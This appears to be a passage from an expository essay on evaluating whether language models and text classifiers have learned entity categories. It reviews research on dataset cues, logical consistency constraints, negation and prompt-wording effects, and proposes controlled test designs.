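In another experiment, the researchers kept the verb phrases and replaced the entities in both statements, which leaves the correct label unchanged. GPT-3.5 recognised far fewer of the entailments:

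| Entities in the statements | Entailments GPT-3.5 recognised |
|---|---|
| original names | 92.3% |
| placeholders such as "location X" | 75.7% |
| rarely mentioned names | 66.5% |
| often mentioned names | 55.3% |

The other two models also recognised fewer entailments after every replacement, though LLaMA lost only 1.5 points with placeholders. All three did worst or nearly worst with names that are mentioned often, even though the new statements were unlikely to appear in their training data. Familiarity with an entity may therefore make it harder for a model to reason from an unfamiliar statement about it. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

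Famous names could distort a category test. They can raise the score when the entailed hypotheses are well-known facts, and may lower it when the premise uses the name for something in an unexpected category, such as the charity Marie Curie.

McKenna and colleagues found that word frequency is another cue that remains when the names change. Broad terms tend to be more common than narrow ones, as "run" is more common than "sprint", so frequency often indicates which statement entails the other. With random premises and placeholder names, the three models gave 1.6 to 2.0 times as many false "entailment" answers when the premise used the rarer wording. "Chemist" is likewise narrower and rarer than "person". A tester can break this pattern by including pairs in which the broader term is rarer, such as "canid" and "dog".

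### Confusing what follows with what is true

A model may use the premise and still favour believable conclusions, as people do. Psychologists call this a content effect. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measured it with 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The syllogisms use chains of categories such as labradors, dogs and canines, so they resemble the material in a category test but contain no named entities.

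Half of the conclusions were true in the real world and half were false, whether or not they followed from the premises. For example, "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs" together imply "Some dogs are cats", provided that canines exist. The argument is valid although its conclusion is false. Without step-by-step reasoning, the language model Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly this often:

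| | Conclusion true in the world | Conclusion false in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

If A is the accuracy on each group, the size of the content effect is:

CE = ½ [(A(valid, true) − A(valid, false)) + (A(invalid, false) − A(invalid, true))]

The effect of believability here is the average of 39.1 and 30.5 points, or 0.348 on a scale where 0 means believability has no effect and 1 means it decides every answer. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect to 0.096. For the newer Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

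Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the activations of both models. The direction that separated "valid" from "invalid" answers was similar to the one that separated "true" from "false", with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical directions. Its similarity to the direction for broader and narrower categories was only 0.10 to 0.13. Adding the true/false direction to the activations changed the models' answers about validity, which is evidence that the similarity contributes to the errors.

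SemEval-2026 Task 11, a shared task, invited researchers to build systems that avoid the effect. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the task's data as 960 syllogisms, balanced between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable ones. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that the organisers divided each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), so a system scored lower if believability influenced its accuracy. The organisers used a slightly different formula for CE.

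Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 100 on the subtask of judging validity. Their system used text-matching rules and a language model to extract the logical form of each syllogism, then looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. This removed the content before the system judged validity, so the score doesn't show that the language model would have ignored believability by itself. A category test can only partly do the same. It can safely replace names with invented ones, but replacing "chemist" and "person" with letters would remove the relation being tested.

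### What current models still fall for

Large language models seem to rely less on the hypothesis alone than the classifiers of 2018 did. *Math Natural Language Inference* replaced the premise in all 279 of its pairs with "Right adjoints preserve limits", an unrelated mathematical fact. Four models from 2024 correctly labelled between 96% and 100% of the altered pairs "neutral". However, a premise on an unrelated subject is easy to recognise as irrelevant. McKenna and colleagues' random premises were a harder test because they still mentioned the entities in the hypothesis.

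*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports similar results for two language models with 27 billion parameters. Their F1 was between 77 and 88 with both the premise and the hypothesis, and between 21 and 29 with the hypothesis alone, below the 33 expected from random guessing. These low scores are weak evidence for *SEA-NLI*'s conclusion that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. On a test with equal numbers of each label, a model that answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing gets an average F1 of about 17, whatever cues the hypotheses contain. Training a classifier on the hypotheses alone would be a stricter check.

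Current models can still make mistakes when several cues point to the same label. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) first tested single cues. They gave GPT-5.1 MultiNLI pairs in which the two statements were very similar, and it answered "entailment" for 40.7% of them, although only 33.3% had that label. They then wrote 6,000 pairs, split equally among the three labels, that each contained five cues for entailment: high word overlap, similar meaning, a shorter hypothesis, a word such as "might", and "he" for someone in a mostly male occupation.

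| Model | Five cues, no extended reasoning | Five cues, extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.1% | 63.4% |

With three of the cues instead of five, GPT-5.1 scored 70.7% without extended reasoning and 87.9% with it. On HANS, where always answering "entailment" scores 50%, Qwen3-235B scored 76.2%.

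Some of the errors on the five-cue pairs may come from disputable labels. In one pair, the premise describes what a constable called Alex did, and the hypothesis says that "he" might have done it. Sun and colleagues label this pair neutral because the premise doesn't give Alex's gender, but many readers would assume that "he" is Alex and answer "entailment". A model that made this assumption in every neutral pair would get them all wrong and could score at most 67%. However, disputable neutral labels don't explain why the models also made more errors on contradictions than on entailments. All four models now have newer versions, and none of these pairs tested entity categories.

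Smaller models trained on SNLI still have the old cues in their training data. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model associated "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction. The paper's remedy is to give less weight in training to pairs that the hypothesis-only model finds easy. Training without this weighting lowered accuracy on SNLI by 0.2 points. This difference is weak evidence that the remedy works, because SNLI's test set contains the same cues, so a model that relied on them less would not necessarily score higher.

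### Controls for a category test

A hypothesis-only baseline detects cues in the hypotheses, but it doesn't remove them or show which ones a model uses. The baseline matters most when the tester trains a new layer on statement pairs, because the layer can learn any cue in them. A model that wasn't trained on the test's pairs can only use cues it learned elsewhere.

A tester can check whether a model relies on the hypothesis by shuffling the premises and comparing the model's answers with the original labels. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, did this with two neural networks trained on SNLI. Accuracy fell from 88% to 40.5% for one and from 70% to 50% for the other. A model that used no cues in the hypothesis would match about 33% of the original labels, so the network that started at 70% relied on those cues more.

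Deleting the pairs with cues is less effective than balancing them. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that if a tester removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Tan and colleagues removed the 20% of SNLI's training pairs that were easiest to predict from word pairs in the hypothesis, and the accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier fell only from 64% to 56%. Removing a random 20% lowered it to 59%.

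In a templated test, the author can balance the cues from the start. This example uses an invented name, two premises, and hypotheses with and without "not":

| Hypothesis | Label after "Velmar is a chemist" | Label after "Velmar is a charity" |
|---|---|---|
| Velmar is a person | entailment | contradiction |
| Velmar is not a person | contradiction | entailment |
| Velmar is an organisation | contradiction | entailment |
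| Velmar is not an organisation | entailment | contradiction |

Each part of the design removes a different cue:

- Balanced negation makes "not" equally common in entailments and contradictions, so the word no longer predicts the label.
- Swapping the premise reverses the label of every hypothesis, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't score above 50%.
- The invented name prevents the model from recalling whether the hypothesis is true.

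The swap requires the premises to include at least one narrower category for every category in the hypotheses. None of the six categories used earlier falls under "planet", so "Velmar is a planet" would always be a contradiction unless the author added a premise such as "Velmar is a gas giant". Invented names also need care, because "Dr Velmar" suggests a person and "Velmar Ltd" a company. McKenna and colleagues' placeholders would be unsuitable, since "location X" states the category. The author should also score the hypotheses with "not" separately, because some models handle negation badly whatever the categories are.

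One surface cue remains in the table. "Chemist" and "person" often occur in similar texts, as do "charity" and "organisation", so a model could pass by checking whether the two category words are related and reversing its answer when it finds "not". Adding contradictions between closely related categories, such as "Velmar is a laboratory" and "Velmar is a chemist", would expose this. So would adding reversed pairs, with "person" in the premise and "chemist" in the hypothesis, because their correct label is neutral.

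## Does a right answer carry over to the statements that follow from it?

A model can complete "A robin is a ___" with "bird" without having a category of birds. The sentence may have appeared in its training data, or the two words may often occur in the same texts. Someone who has the category also accepts that robins are birds, denies that every bird is a robin, denies that a robin is a fish, and concludes that a robin is an animal after learning that all birds are animals. If a model gets the original statement right but most of these wrong, it has probably learned little more than that statement.

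A tester can write each demand as a constraint on which statements the model accepts. In the formulas below, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", → means "if the left side is true, then the right side is true", and ↔ means "both sides are true or neither is".

| Constraint | Formula | Satisfied by chance | By accepting everything | By rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | a robin is a bird ↔ robins are birds | 1/2 | yes | yes |
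| Direction | every robin is a bird ∧ ¬(every bird is a robin) | 1/4 | no | no |
| Disjointness | ¬(a robin is a bird ∧ a robin is a fish) | 3/4 | no | yes |
| Implication | a robin is a bird → a robin is an animal | 3/4 | yes | yes |
| Chain | (a robin is a bird ∧ every bird is an animal) → a robin is an animal | 7/8 | yes | yes |
| Negation | exactly one of "a robin is a bird" and "a robin is not a bird" | 1/2 | no | no |

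The chance column counts the combinations of accepting and rejecting statements that satisfy the constraint. A chain has three statements and so eight combinations, and only accepting both premises while rejecting the conclusion breaks it. A model that rejects every statement never breaks a chain, so consistency is worth measuring only alongside correctness.

The constraints apply directly to statement pairs. If a model labels the pairs chemist–scientist and scientist–person as entailment, it should give chemist–person the same label. To satisfy the constraint on direction, it only has to avoid labeling person–chemist as entailment. Most of the evidence below is less direct because it comes from common nouns such as "robin" and from models filling in a missing word.

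### Singular and plural

In an earlier test with 18 nouns and nine categories, such as bird, vehicle and tool, BERT picked the right category for all 18 nouns. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, extended the test to 576 nouns from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and put each noun in the singular ("A robin is a ___") and the plural ("robins are ___"). BERT was right 67.5% of the time in the singular and 44.1% in the plural, where, for example, it chose "trees" from the nine categories to complete "cars are ___".

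| Result for a noun | Share of nouns |
|---|---|
| right in both forms | 36.6% |
| right in the singular only | 30.9% |
| right in the plural only | 7.4% |
| wrong in both | 25.0% |

BERT got the plural right for 54% of the nouns it had right in the singular, and for 23% of the others. So a right answer in the singular did make a right answer in the plural more likely, but the chance was still only slightly better than even.

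Word2vec, a much simpler method, was more consistent. It gives each word one fixed vector, and the researchers had it choose the category whose vector was closest to the noun's. It got both forms right for 43.8% of nouns, although it can represent only that two words are similar, not that one category contains another. BERT scored 78.3%, above its average, on pairs that occur on Wikipedia in the form "[noun] is a [category]". Ravichander and colleagues suspected that BERT was mostly retrieving statements it had seen.

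They also trained an activation probe, a small classifier that uses BERT's vectors for two nouns to decide whether one names a category that contains the other. The probe was right 92.8% of the time on new nouns from familiar categories, but only 58.5% of the time when the categories were also new, against 50% for guessing. It had apparently learned what BERT's vectors for birds or vehicles look like rather than a general relation between narrow and broad categories.

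### Chains

WordNet also supplies chains in which each noun falls under the next, such as humanoid, automaton and artifact. In *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, Lin and Ng (2022) checked 666 of these chains with another activation probe rather than by asking BERT questions. They took BERT's vector for each noun in an example sentence, joined the vectors of two nouns, and gave the result the label of the most similar pair in a labelled set.

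The method labelled 72.6% of all pairs correctly. It recognised the conclusion, such as humanoid–artifact, in 66.2% of all chains, and in 82.4% of the chains where it had recognised both links. The second figure would have been 100% if the method had always inferred the conclusion from the links.

The rise from 66.2% to 82.4% may have little to do with chaining, even though it looks like partial success. The conclusion shares "humanoid" with one link and "artifact" with the other. If the vector for "humanoid" resembles those of other narrow nouns, and the vector for "artifact" resembles those of other broad nouns, the method will tend to get all three pairs right together.

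### The reverse statement

"Robin" and "bird" are just as closely associated in the false statement "every bird is a robin", so the reverse is a good way to tell subsumption from mere association. Guerin and Chemla (2023), in *It is a Bird Therefore it is a Robin*, compared how likely BERT and three related models found the broader word in each position:

σ = log [ P("bird" in "A robin is a ___") / P("bird" in "A ___ is a robin") ]

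A positive score means the model favors the right direction. For the standard version of BERT, the average score was positive on all four sources of noun pairs, ranging from 0.38 to 1.14, but scores varied widely, with standard deviations of about 3 to 4. Across more than 160,000 pairs, the model favored the wrong direction an average of 45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That figure probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers acknowledge that many of the nouns are obscure. They also let each direction use whichever article the model gave the highest probability, including "the", and "The bird is a robin" is a good sentence. A tester can avoid the article problem by writing "every bird is a robin", or by using statement pairs and asking whether one statement follows from the other.

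Guerin and Chemla then tested "therefore" and "because", which express such inferences. "Therefore" should fit "It's a robin, therefore it's a bird" better than "It's a bird, therefore it's a robin", and "because" should fit better in the opposite order. On each of the four sources, BERT's average preference was right for "therefore" and wrong for "because". The researchers concede that people may not use "because" as the exact converse of "therefore" either.

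### Every level at once

Newer and larger models mostly answer direct questions about categories correctly, so researchers have tested whether they can use that knowledge in a task. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) gave models a written description of a scene and a question about an object in it, such as whether there are any dogs. They then replaced "dogs" with each broader category in turn: canines, mammals, vertebrates and animals. Each question came with four others about things not in the scene, and a model got credit only if it answered all five correctly.

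Let c₀ be 1 if the model gets credit for the original question and 0 if it doesn't, and let c₁ to cₖ be the same for the k broader versions. The strictest of their measures, which they took from earlier work on images, is:

hierarchical consistency = the average of c₀ × c₁ × … × cₖ over all original questions

One wrong answer reduces the product to zero. The dog example has five levels with five questions each, so the model must give 25 right answers. If it answered each question correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete only 60% of such chains. The researchers say the measure may be "overly strict". A model that fails on the word "canine" also gets no credit for any question about dogs, wolves and foxes, though the only problem may be that one uncommon word.

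Their conditional accuracy is less strict. It is the share of broader versions the model gets right, counting only those whose original question it also got right. A model that handles dogs, mammals, vertebrates and animals but fails on canines scores 75% on that chain, compared with zero for hierarchical consistency. Together, the two measures show whether a low score comes from a few failures or from widespread ones.

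Qin and colleagues tested seven language models and, for each, a version with further training on images and text. Although the task contained no images, six of the seven image-trained versions did better on it. Most scored close to chance without the scene description, so they hadn't memorised the answers. But on direct questions, such as whether it is true that a cat is a feline, most pairs of models did about equally well. Models with nearly the same stated knowledge of categories thus differed in how well they applied it. A statement pair is much closer to the direct question than to the task, so passing it is limited evidence that a model will do well on the task.

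### ProbCT

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, September 2026) introduced ProbCT, the most systematic recent test suite. It covers 12 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. All are base models, so the researchers take the probabilities the models give to the next word and rescale them to estimate whether a word is an acceptable continuation. A model passes an item if it satisfies the constraint with a higher probability than the chance level in the table at the start of this section.

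| Constraint | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 12B | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 81.0% | 40.4% | 35.2–81.0% |
| Implication | 79.7% | 45.2% | 45.2–82.8% |
| Negation | 18.5% | 19.2% | 15.9–23.1% |
| Exclusive categories | 48.7% | 54.7% | 48.7–68.2% |
| Exclusive places | 18.5% | 23.8% | 9.1–31.5% |

It would be surprising if a model with 12 billion parameters were really half as good at chains as one with 270 million, and the details suggest that it isn't. For an implication whose two statements have probabilities p and q, the probability of satisfying the constraint is:

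P(satisfied) = 1 − p(1 − q)

One item tests the constraint that if *Ctenocephalides felis*, the cat flea, is a type of flea, it is a type of insect. The small model gave "flea" 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, so it satisfied the constraint with a probability of 0.98. The large model gave "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03, so its probability was only about 0.2. It failed because it put most of its probability on "flea", which is correct and more precise, and that left little for "insect". This doesn't mean it would classify the statement "a flea is an insect" as false.

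The rescaling should reduce this competition between words, but it raises a word's probability less when the model gives substantial probability to only a few continuations. A confident right answer therefore gets the least correction. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse, and one of their checks supports the warning. When they required the models to accept every true statement in an item, so that rejecting the premise no longer helped, the smallest Gemma model passed 40.8% of the chain items and the largest passed 45.1%. But the large Llama model still did worse than the small one, at 51.3% compared with 64.5%.

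The tests of exclusive categories and places require a model to accept exactly one of two statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". A model that gives both a low probability fails, even though it has not contradicted itself. The scores for places depend heavily on the rescaling method. The largest Gemma model got 23.8%, 44.4% and 59.4% under the three methods the researchers tried.

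The negation results are harder to explain away, because no model passed even a quarter of the items under any of the three methods. A model can fail an item by accepting the same word after both "is a" and "is not a", so these models may well be relying on association here, as BERT did. But all 12 are base models and small by late-2026 standards, so the result may not extend to the systems people now use as classifiers.

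### Features that come with a category

Knowing a category also means knowing what its members are usually like, and when an exception applies. Airplanes are fast, and so are red airplanes, but airplanes with broken engines are not. LECAT, a test from November 2026, measures whether language models make such adjustments. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, used 199 pairs of a category and a feature, and compared how strongly a model favours the feature word after different descriptions. For "fast", the expected order is:

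airplanes with strong engines > airplanes ≳ red airplanes > airplanes with broken engines > slow airplanes

The sign ≳ means "higher or about the same". They tested ten sizes of Pythia, an older family of open models, and two sizes of the newer OLMo 3. The results for neighbouring steps in this order were mixed:

- The bare category scored at least about as high as the category with an irrelevant detail in 71.4% of cases for the smallest Pythia model, and in 95.5% for two of the larger ones.
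- A strengthening detail raised the score in 81.9% of cases for the smallest model, but in only 49.7% for the largest OLMo model.
- A weakening detail lowered the score below that for an irrelevant detail in 44.7% to 58.3% of cases, which is close to guessing.
- A weakening detail scored above an outright contradiction in just 10.1% to 24.1% of cases.

The 95.5% doesn't quite show that larger models still attribute a feature to an entity when an irrelevant detail is added. A model that scored "red airplanes are fast" far below "airplanes are fast" could also pass the comparison. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models have memorised the bare statement more strongly, which would also explain why a helpful detail no longer raises the score.

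I expect a human reader to dispute some of the other comparisons too. For the feature "intelligent", one weakening example is "wooden pigs" and the contradiction is "unintelligent pigs". It is not obvious that "wooden pigs" should score higher. The word "unintelligent" may also make "intelligent" a more likely continuation because the two words are related. Of the 199 pairs, 50 are stereotypes about nationality or gender, such as "Japanese" and "hardworking", which have no correct answer to carry over.

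A small training experiment gives clearer evidence about why one right statement is not enough. The researchers trained models with 68 million parameters on children's stories that mentioned two invented categories, poor "valins" and fast "pezzdens". A model trained only on stories that repeated these facts rated the bare statement at least as high as the irrelevant variants 90% of the time, but it rated the feature higher after a strengthening detail only 3% of the time. With stories in which the feature depended on circumstances, the figures were 35% and 62%. A mixture of story types did best overall, but its average of 51% was about what a random order would score.

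### Are people any more consistent?

People break some of these constraints too. Many would call a car seat a seat and agree that seats are furniture, yet hesitate to call a car seat furniture. They probably read "seats are furniture" as a claim about typical seats, not all seats. People also rate membership by degree, and they gave a mayor low ratings as a type of person. If people use loose categories, it seems unreasonable to require a text classifier to follow a strict taxonomy.

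This is a good reason to choose chains carefully, but it doesn't justify "cars are trees". In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) gave people and six language models the same unfinished sentences, such as "a robin is a kind of ___". People did significantly better than the models on all six word relations tested, including the relation of a narrower category to a broader one. The study pooled many people's answers, so it doesn't show how often one person's answers conflict. It also predates the strongest current models.

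Another objection is that a classifier may not need the whole structure. One that sorts names in news text into person, organisation and place can do this without knowing that every bird is an animal, or even that every chemist is a scientist. Ravichander and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They think a model has to be systematic before anyone credits it with knowledge as they would a person, but it can be a useful tool without being systematic.

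The objection is valid against testing a news classifier on robins. It doesn't apply when a developer says that the classifier has learned what a person is, because that claim goes beyond accuracy on news text. It implies at least that the classifier counts chemists as people and doesn't count charities as people.

### Constraints a tester can fairly impose

Which constraints are fair depends on what someone claims about the classifier and on whether the categories really obey them. For entity categories, these conditions seem reasonable:

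- **Direction** is fair for any model that can answer statement pairs. It is also the most useful constraint, because neither association nor a habit of giving one answer can satisfy it.
- **Disjointness** is fair for categories that cannot overlap, such as person and planet. It should forbid accepting both statements without requiring the model to accept one. A pass means nothing for a classifier that can output only one label.
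- **Implication and chains** are fair when every link holds without exception, as with chemist, scientist and person. The tester should count only the cases where the model accepted the premises, and report how many there were, so that a model can't pass by rejecting everything.
- **Number** applies to statements about categories, such as "chemists are people". Most names have no useful plural, so it has little place in a test of named entities.
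- **Negation** is fair for a model that has to handle negated text, but it belongs in a separate score.
- **Typical features** are not strict constraints at all. "Chemists work in laboratories" has too many exceptions for a wrong answer to count against the category.

A model that makes occasional mistakes will break some constraints by accident, so it will not always satisfy even the fair ones. It is more informative to compare, as the results on BERT's plurals allowed, how often the model gets a further statement right when it got the original right with how often it does so when it got the original wrong. If the two rates are close, the right answer to the original hardly carried over to the further statements.

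## Can a classifier fail only because of the wording?

A classifier can get a statement pair wrong and still have learned the distinction that the pair tests. Suppose that a news classifier labels chemists as people in article after article but labels the name in "Velmar is a chemist" a place. It may lack the category, or something in the wording may have caused the error. Three problems with wording are worth checking for:

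- The sentence form is unfamiliar. News articles seldom contain four-word definitions of invented names.
- The model misreads a single word, usually "not".
- The name of a label doesn't say what the label covers. One set of guidelines may count a committee as an organisation, and another may not.

To tell these apart, the tester changes one aspect of the wording at a time:

| Suspected cause | Change to the test | Result that supports it |
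|---|---|---|
| sentence form | put the same categories in different sentences | the model gets most categories right in some sentences and wrong in others |
| a misread "not" | compare each statement with its negation | the model gives both about the same probability |
| label name | rename the label, or write out its rule | the errors change with the name, or shrink once the rule is there |

### Rewording a template

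Much of the evidence on sentence form comes from tests of social bias, where researchers often build a benchmark from one template. One benchmark has about two million pairs like "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel". The correct label is always neutral, so a model shows bias if it answers "neutral" less often for one gender. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, trained RoBERTa on SNLI and tested it on these pairs. The model answered "neutral" 11.4 percentage points less often for women than for men. With the same statements in the passive, as in "A bagel was bought by the doctor", it answered "neutral" 17.5 points more often for women.

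Their fill-in test is closer to a category template. It used the sentence "[person] is [trait]" to measure whether RoBERTa associated each trait more with men or with women. The model associated 22% of positive traits more with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised that share to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. "Was" isn't an exact paraphrase of "is", but the change of tense shouldn't affect which gender a trait is associated with.

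In a third test, on sentiment, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about gender bias. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in nine of the 13 a difference only lost statistical significance, which can happen after a small change in the average. Only one rewording reversed the direction of the bias.

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, found that rewording can also change which of two models looks more biased. They negated the verb in both statements of the bagel pairs, which leaves the correct label neutral. The measured bias of one older network fell from 41.64 to 13.40, and it swapped ranks with RoBERTa. They concluded that such benchmarks measure other errors along with bias. But this edit changes the sentence and also adds a word that many models misread, so we can't tell which of the two caused the drop.

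All these models are small by the standards of late 2026. Larger models seem to depend less on the template, though they still have trouble with some formats. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) had Jev and GPT-6 Luna rate the average intelligence of residents in 500 places around the world. A model has no good basis for such ratings, so any consistent pattern is a sign of bias. The researchers asked the original question and four variants, which had a new introduction, a paraphrased topic, a scale from 1 to 5 and a reversed scale, respectively.

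Under every wording, Jev gave lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality. When it received place names, the correlation between its ratings and infant mortality was between −0.83 and −0.90. GPT-6 Luna's correlation varied more, from −0.62 with the original wording to −0.01 with the reversed scale. The reversed scale also made GPT-6 Luna refuse more often, raising its refusal rate from 10% to 61% when it received coordinates instead of names.

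The reversed scale also produced a clear false failure. With the normal scale and place names, Jev's ratings of infant mortality itself correlated at 0.90 with the real figures. With the reversed scale, the correlation was −0.10, because Jev spread its probability almost evenly over the scale. A tester who used only the reversed scale would have concluded that Jev hadn't learned where infant mortality is high.

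### Choosing the question

The layout of a prompt can also cause failures. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, Kumar (2026) used a language model that fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right. When one prompt listed all the labels, each followed by a blank for "yes" or "no", the model filled the first blank with "yes" for 99.4% of texts in an emotion dataset and for every text in a Reuters news dataset. Kumar then gave each label its own prompt, with the question "Does this document express [label]?". Macro F1 on the Reuters texts rose from 10.9 to 38.2, so much of the apparent failure came from the layout.

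Kumar used 200 labelled examples to choose the wording of the question for each dataset. On Jigsaw, a dataset of toxic comments, one wording gave the best macro F1 and another gave the best micro F1. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so it depends mostly on common labels. He acknowledges that separate prompts don't remove the influence of wording.

Choosing a wording this way is reasonable for someone who wants a working classifier. In a category test, it changes the question from whether the model makes a distinction to whether it can do so with a favourable wording. Both are worth knowing, but the tester should choose the wording using examples that are not in the test and report the scores for the other wordings too.

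### When rigid scoring creates the difference

Some of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded prompts. They scored the answers first by the usual rigid methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the listed options, and then by asking another language model whether each written answer matched the correct one.

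On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of the language model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Switching to this judge also raised the average correlation between any two prompts' rankings of the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

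The main problem was that rigid scoring counted some correct answers as wrong. A language-model judge can remedy this, but so can a rule-based scorer that recognises equivalent expressions. Hua and colleagues used such a scorer on mathematics problems, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's.

People then checked a sample of 50 questions per benchmark. For 73% of them, the model was either right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, it was right under some prompts and wrong under others, even though its average accuracy hardly changed. Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that wording has little effect. But a category test may have only three entailed category pairs, so a change in individual answers matters more there than in a large benchmark.

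Rigid scoring also can't explain RoBERTa's results on the bagel pairs. The model outputs one of three labels, not text, so the scorer had no written answer to misinterpret. The same is true of any fine-tuned encoder or typed decision model. If these models change their answers when the template changes, the cause is the model or how the program builds its input.

A tester can check whether the wording is causing the failure by using the same template with categories the classifier is known to distinguish. If the classifier fails on those too, the template is probably at fault. If it handles doctors and banks in "[entity] is a [category]" but not chemists and charities, the wording alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

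### Missing the word "not"

"Not" can help a model pass if it predicts the label, but it can also make a model fail on a category it has learned. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any other city would be a good answer to the second. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" and left the rest of each question unchanged. Then they counted how often a model that had answered the original correctly gave the same answer to the negated version:

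| Model | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

When the models did change their answer, the new one was of the right kind 87% to 98% of the time, such as another city. These errors therefore show that a model didn't exclude the one answer the question ruled out, but they are weak evidence about whether it has the category "city".

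The models also repeated their answer more often when they had been more confident in it. To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined the activations of four open models. In Gemma 3 12B, adding a negation shifted the activations in a similar direction whatever the question was about, and subtracting that shift brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift weakens the original answer and strengthens a default alternative, such as Paris. If the original answer has strong enough support, the model still gives it.

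If the same holds for statements about categories, a model that accepts "Marie Curie is a person" with very high confidence could be especially likely to accept "Marie Curie is not a person" too. A category test assumes the opposite. However, "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and naming an alternative is a different task from judging a statement, so the rates may not be similar for category statements.

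The evidence on yes/no questions is closer to a category test. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* compares questions with their negations on seven tasks. With the negated questions, all four open typed decision models fell from above chance to about as far below it. A model that ignores the negation produces this pattern. If it is right on 70% of the original questions and gives the same answers to the negated ones, it will be right on 30% of those, because the correct answers have reversed.

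A tester can check whether the model ignored the negation in an individual statement. Let p be the model's probability for "Velmar is a person" and q its probability for "Velmar is not a person", given the same premise. If the model used the negation, p + q should be close to 1. If it ignored the negation, q will be close to p. With p = 0.9, for instance, a q of 0.1 suggests that the model used "not", and a q of 0.9 suggests that it didn't. The check can't distinguish these cases when p is near 0.5, because q would be near 0.5 in both.

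Jev may handle negation better than the open models, since its two probabilities added up to nearly one in Li and colleagues' test with NLI labels.

### Rules that the label name leaves out

The third kind of false failure happens when the model and the people who wrote the labels use a word differently. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, found that this was the most common reason for errors when Jev, a typed decision model, replaced the classifiers or other predictors in 24 papers from language-processing conferences. Jev received no training examples, and its instructions came from the papers' prompts, guidelines and label definitions. They call the resulting 46 English test sets TDM-Gauntlet.

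Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets, counting a score up to 0.5 points lower as a match. The 12 include all eight test sets where the published method had not learned from the paper's labelled data, but only four of the 38 where it had. The researchers deliberately included many hard cases, so this result isn't an estimate of how often Jev could replace a classifier in general.

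On the other 34 test sets, Šuppa and Kopčan assigned one main cause to each shortfall:

| Main cause | Test sets |
|---|---|
| an annotation rule that the label name doesn't state | 18 |
| a very large set of labels with uninformative names | 4 |
| probabilities too coarse for the published method | 1 |
| other or unclear | 11 |

One of the 18 is a set of hateful posts with the label "Incitement to Violence". The annotators also used this label for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev used the ordinary meaning of the words and gave the label to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150. A person who had never seen the guidelines would probably have made the same mistake.

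The count of 18 depends on judgement, because a language model drafted the causes from the evidence and one researcher checked them, keeping 27 of the 34. The researchers also tested the explanation directly. They collected 65 sentences that stated a rule, such as when to use a neutral label, from 20 sets of improved questions. Adding these sentences to the original questions raised the score by an average of 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). Removing them from the improved questions lowered the score by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

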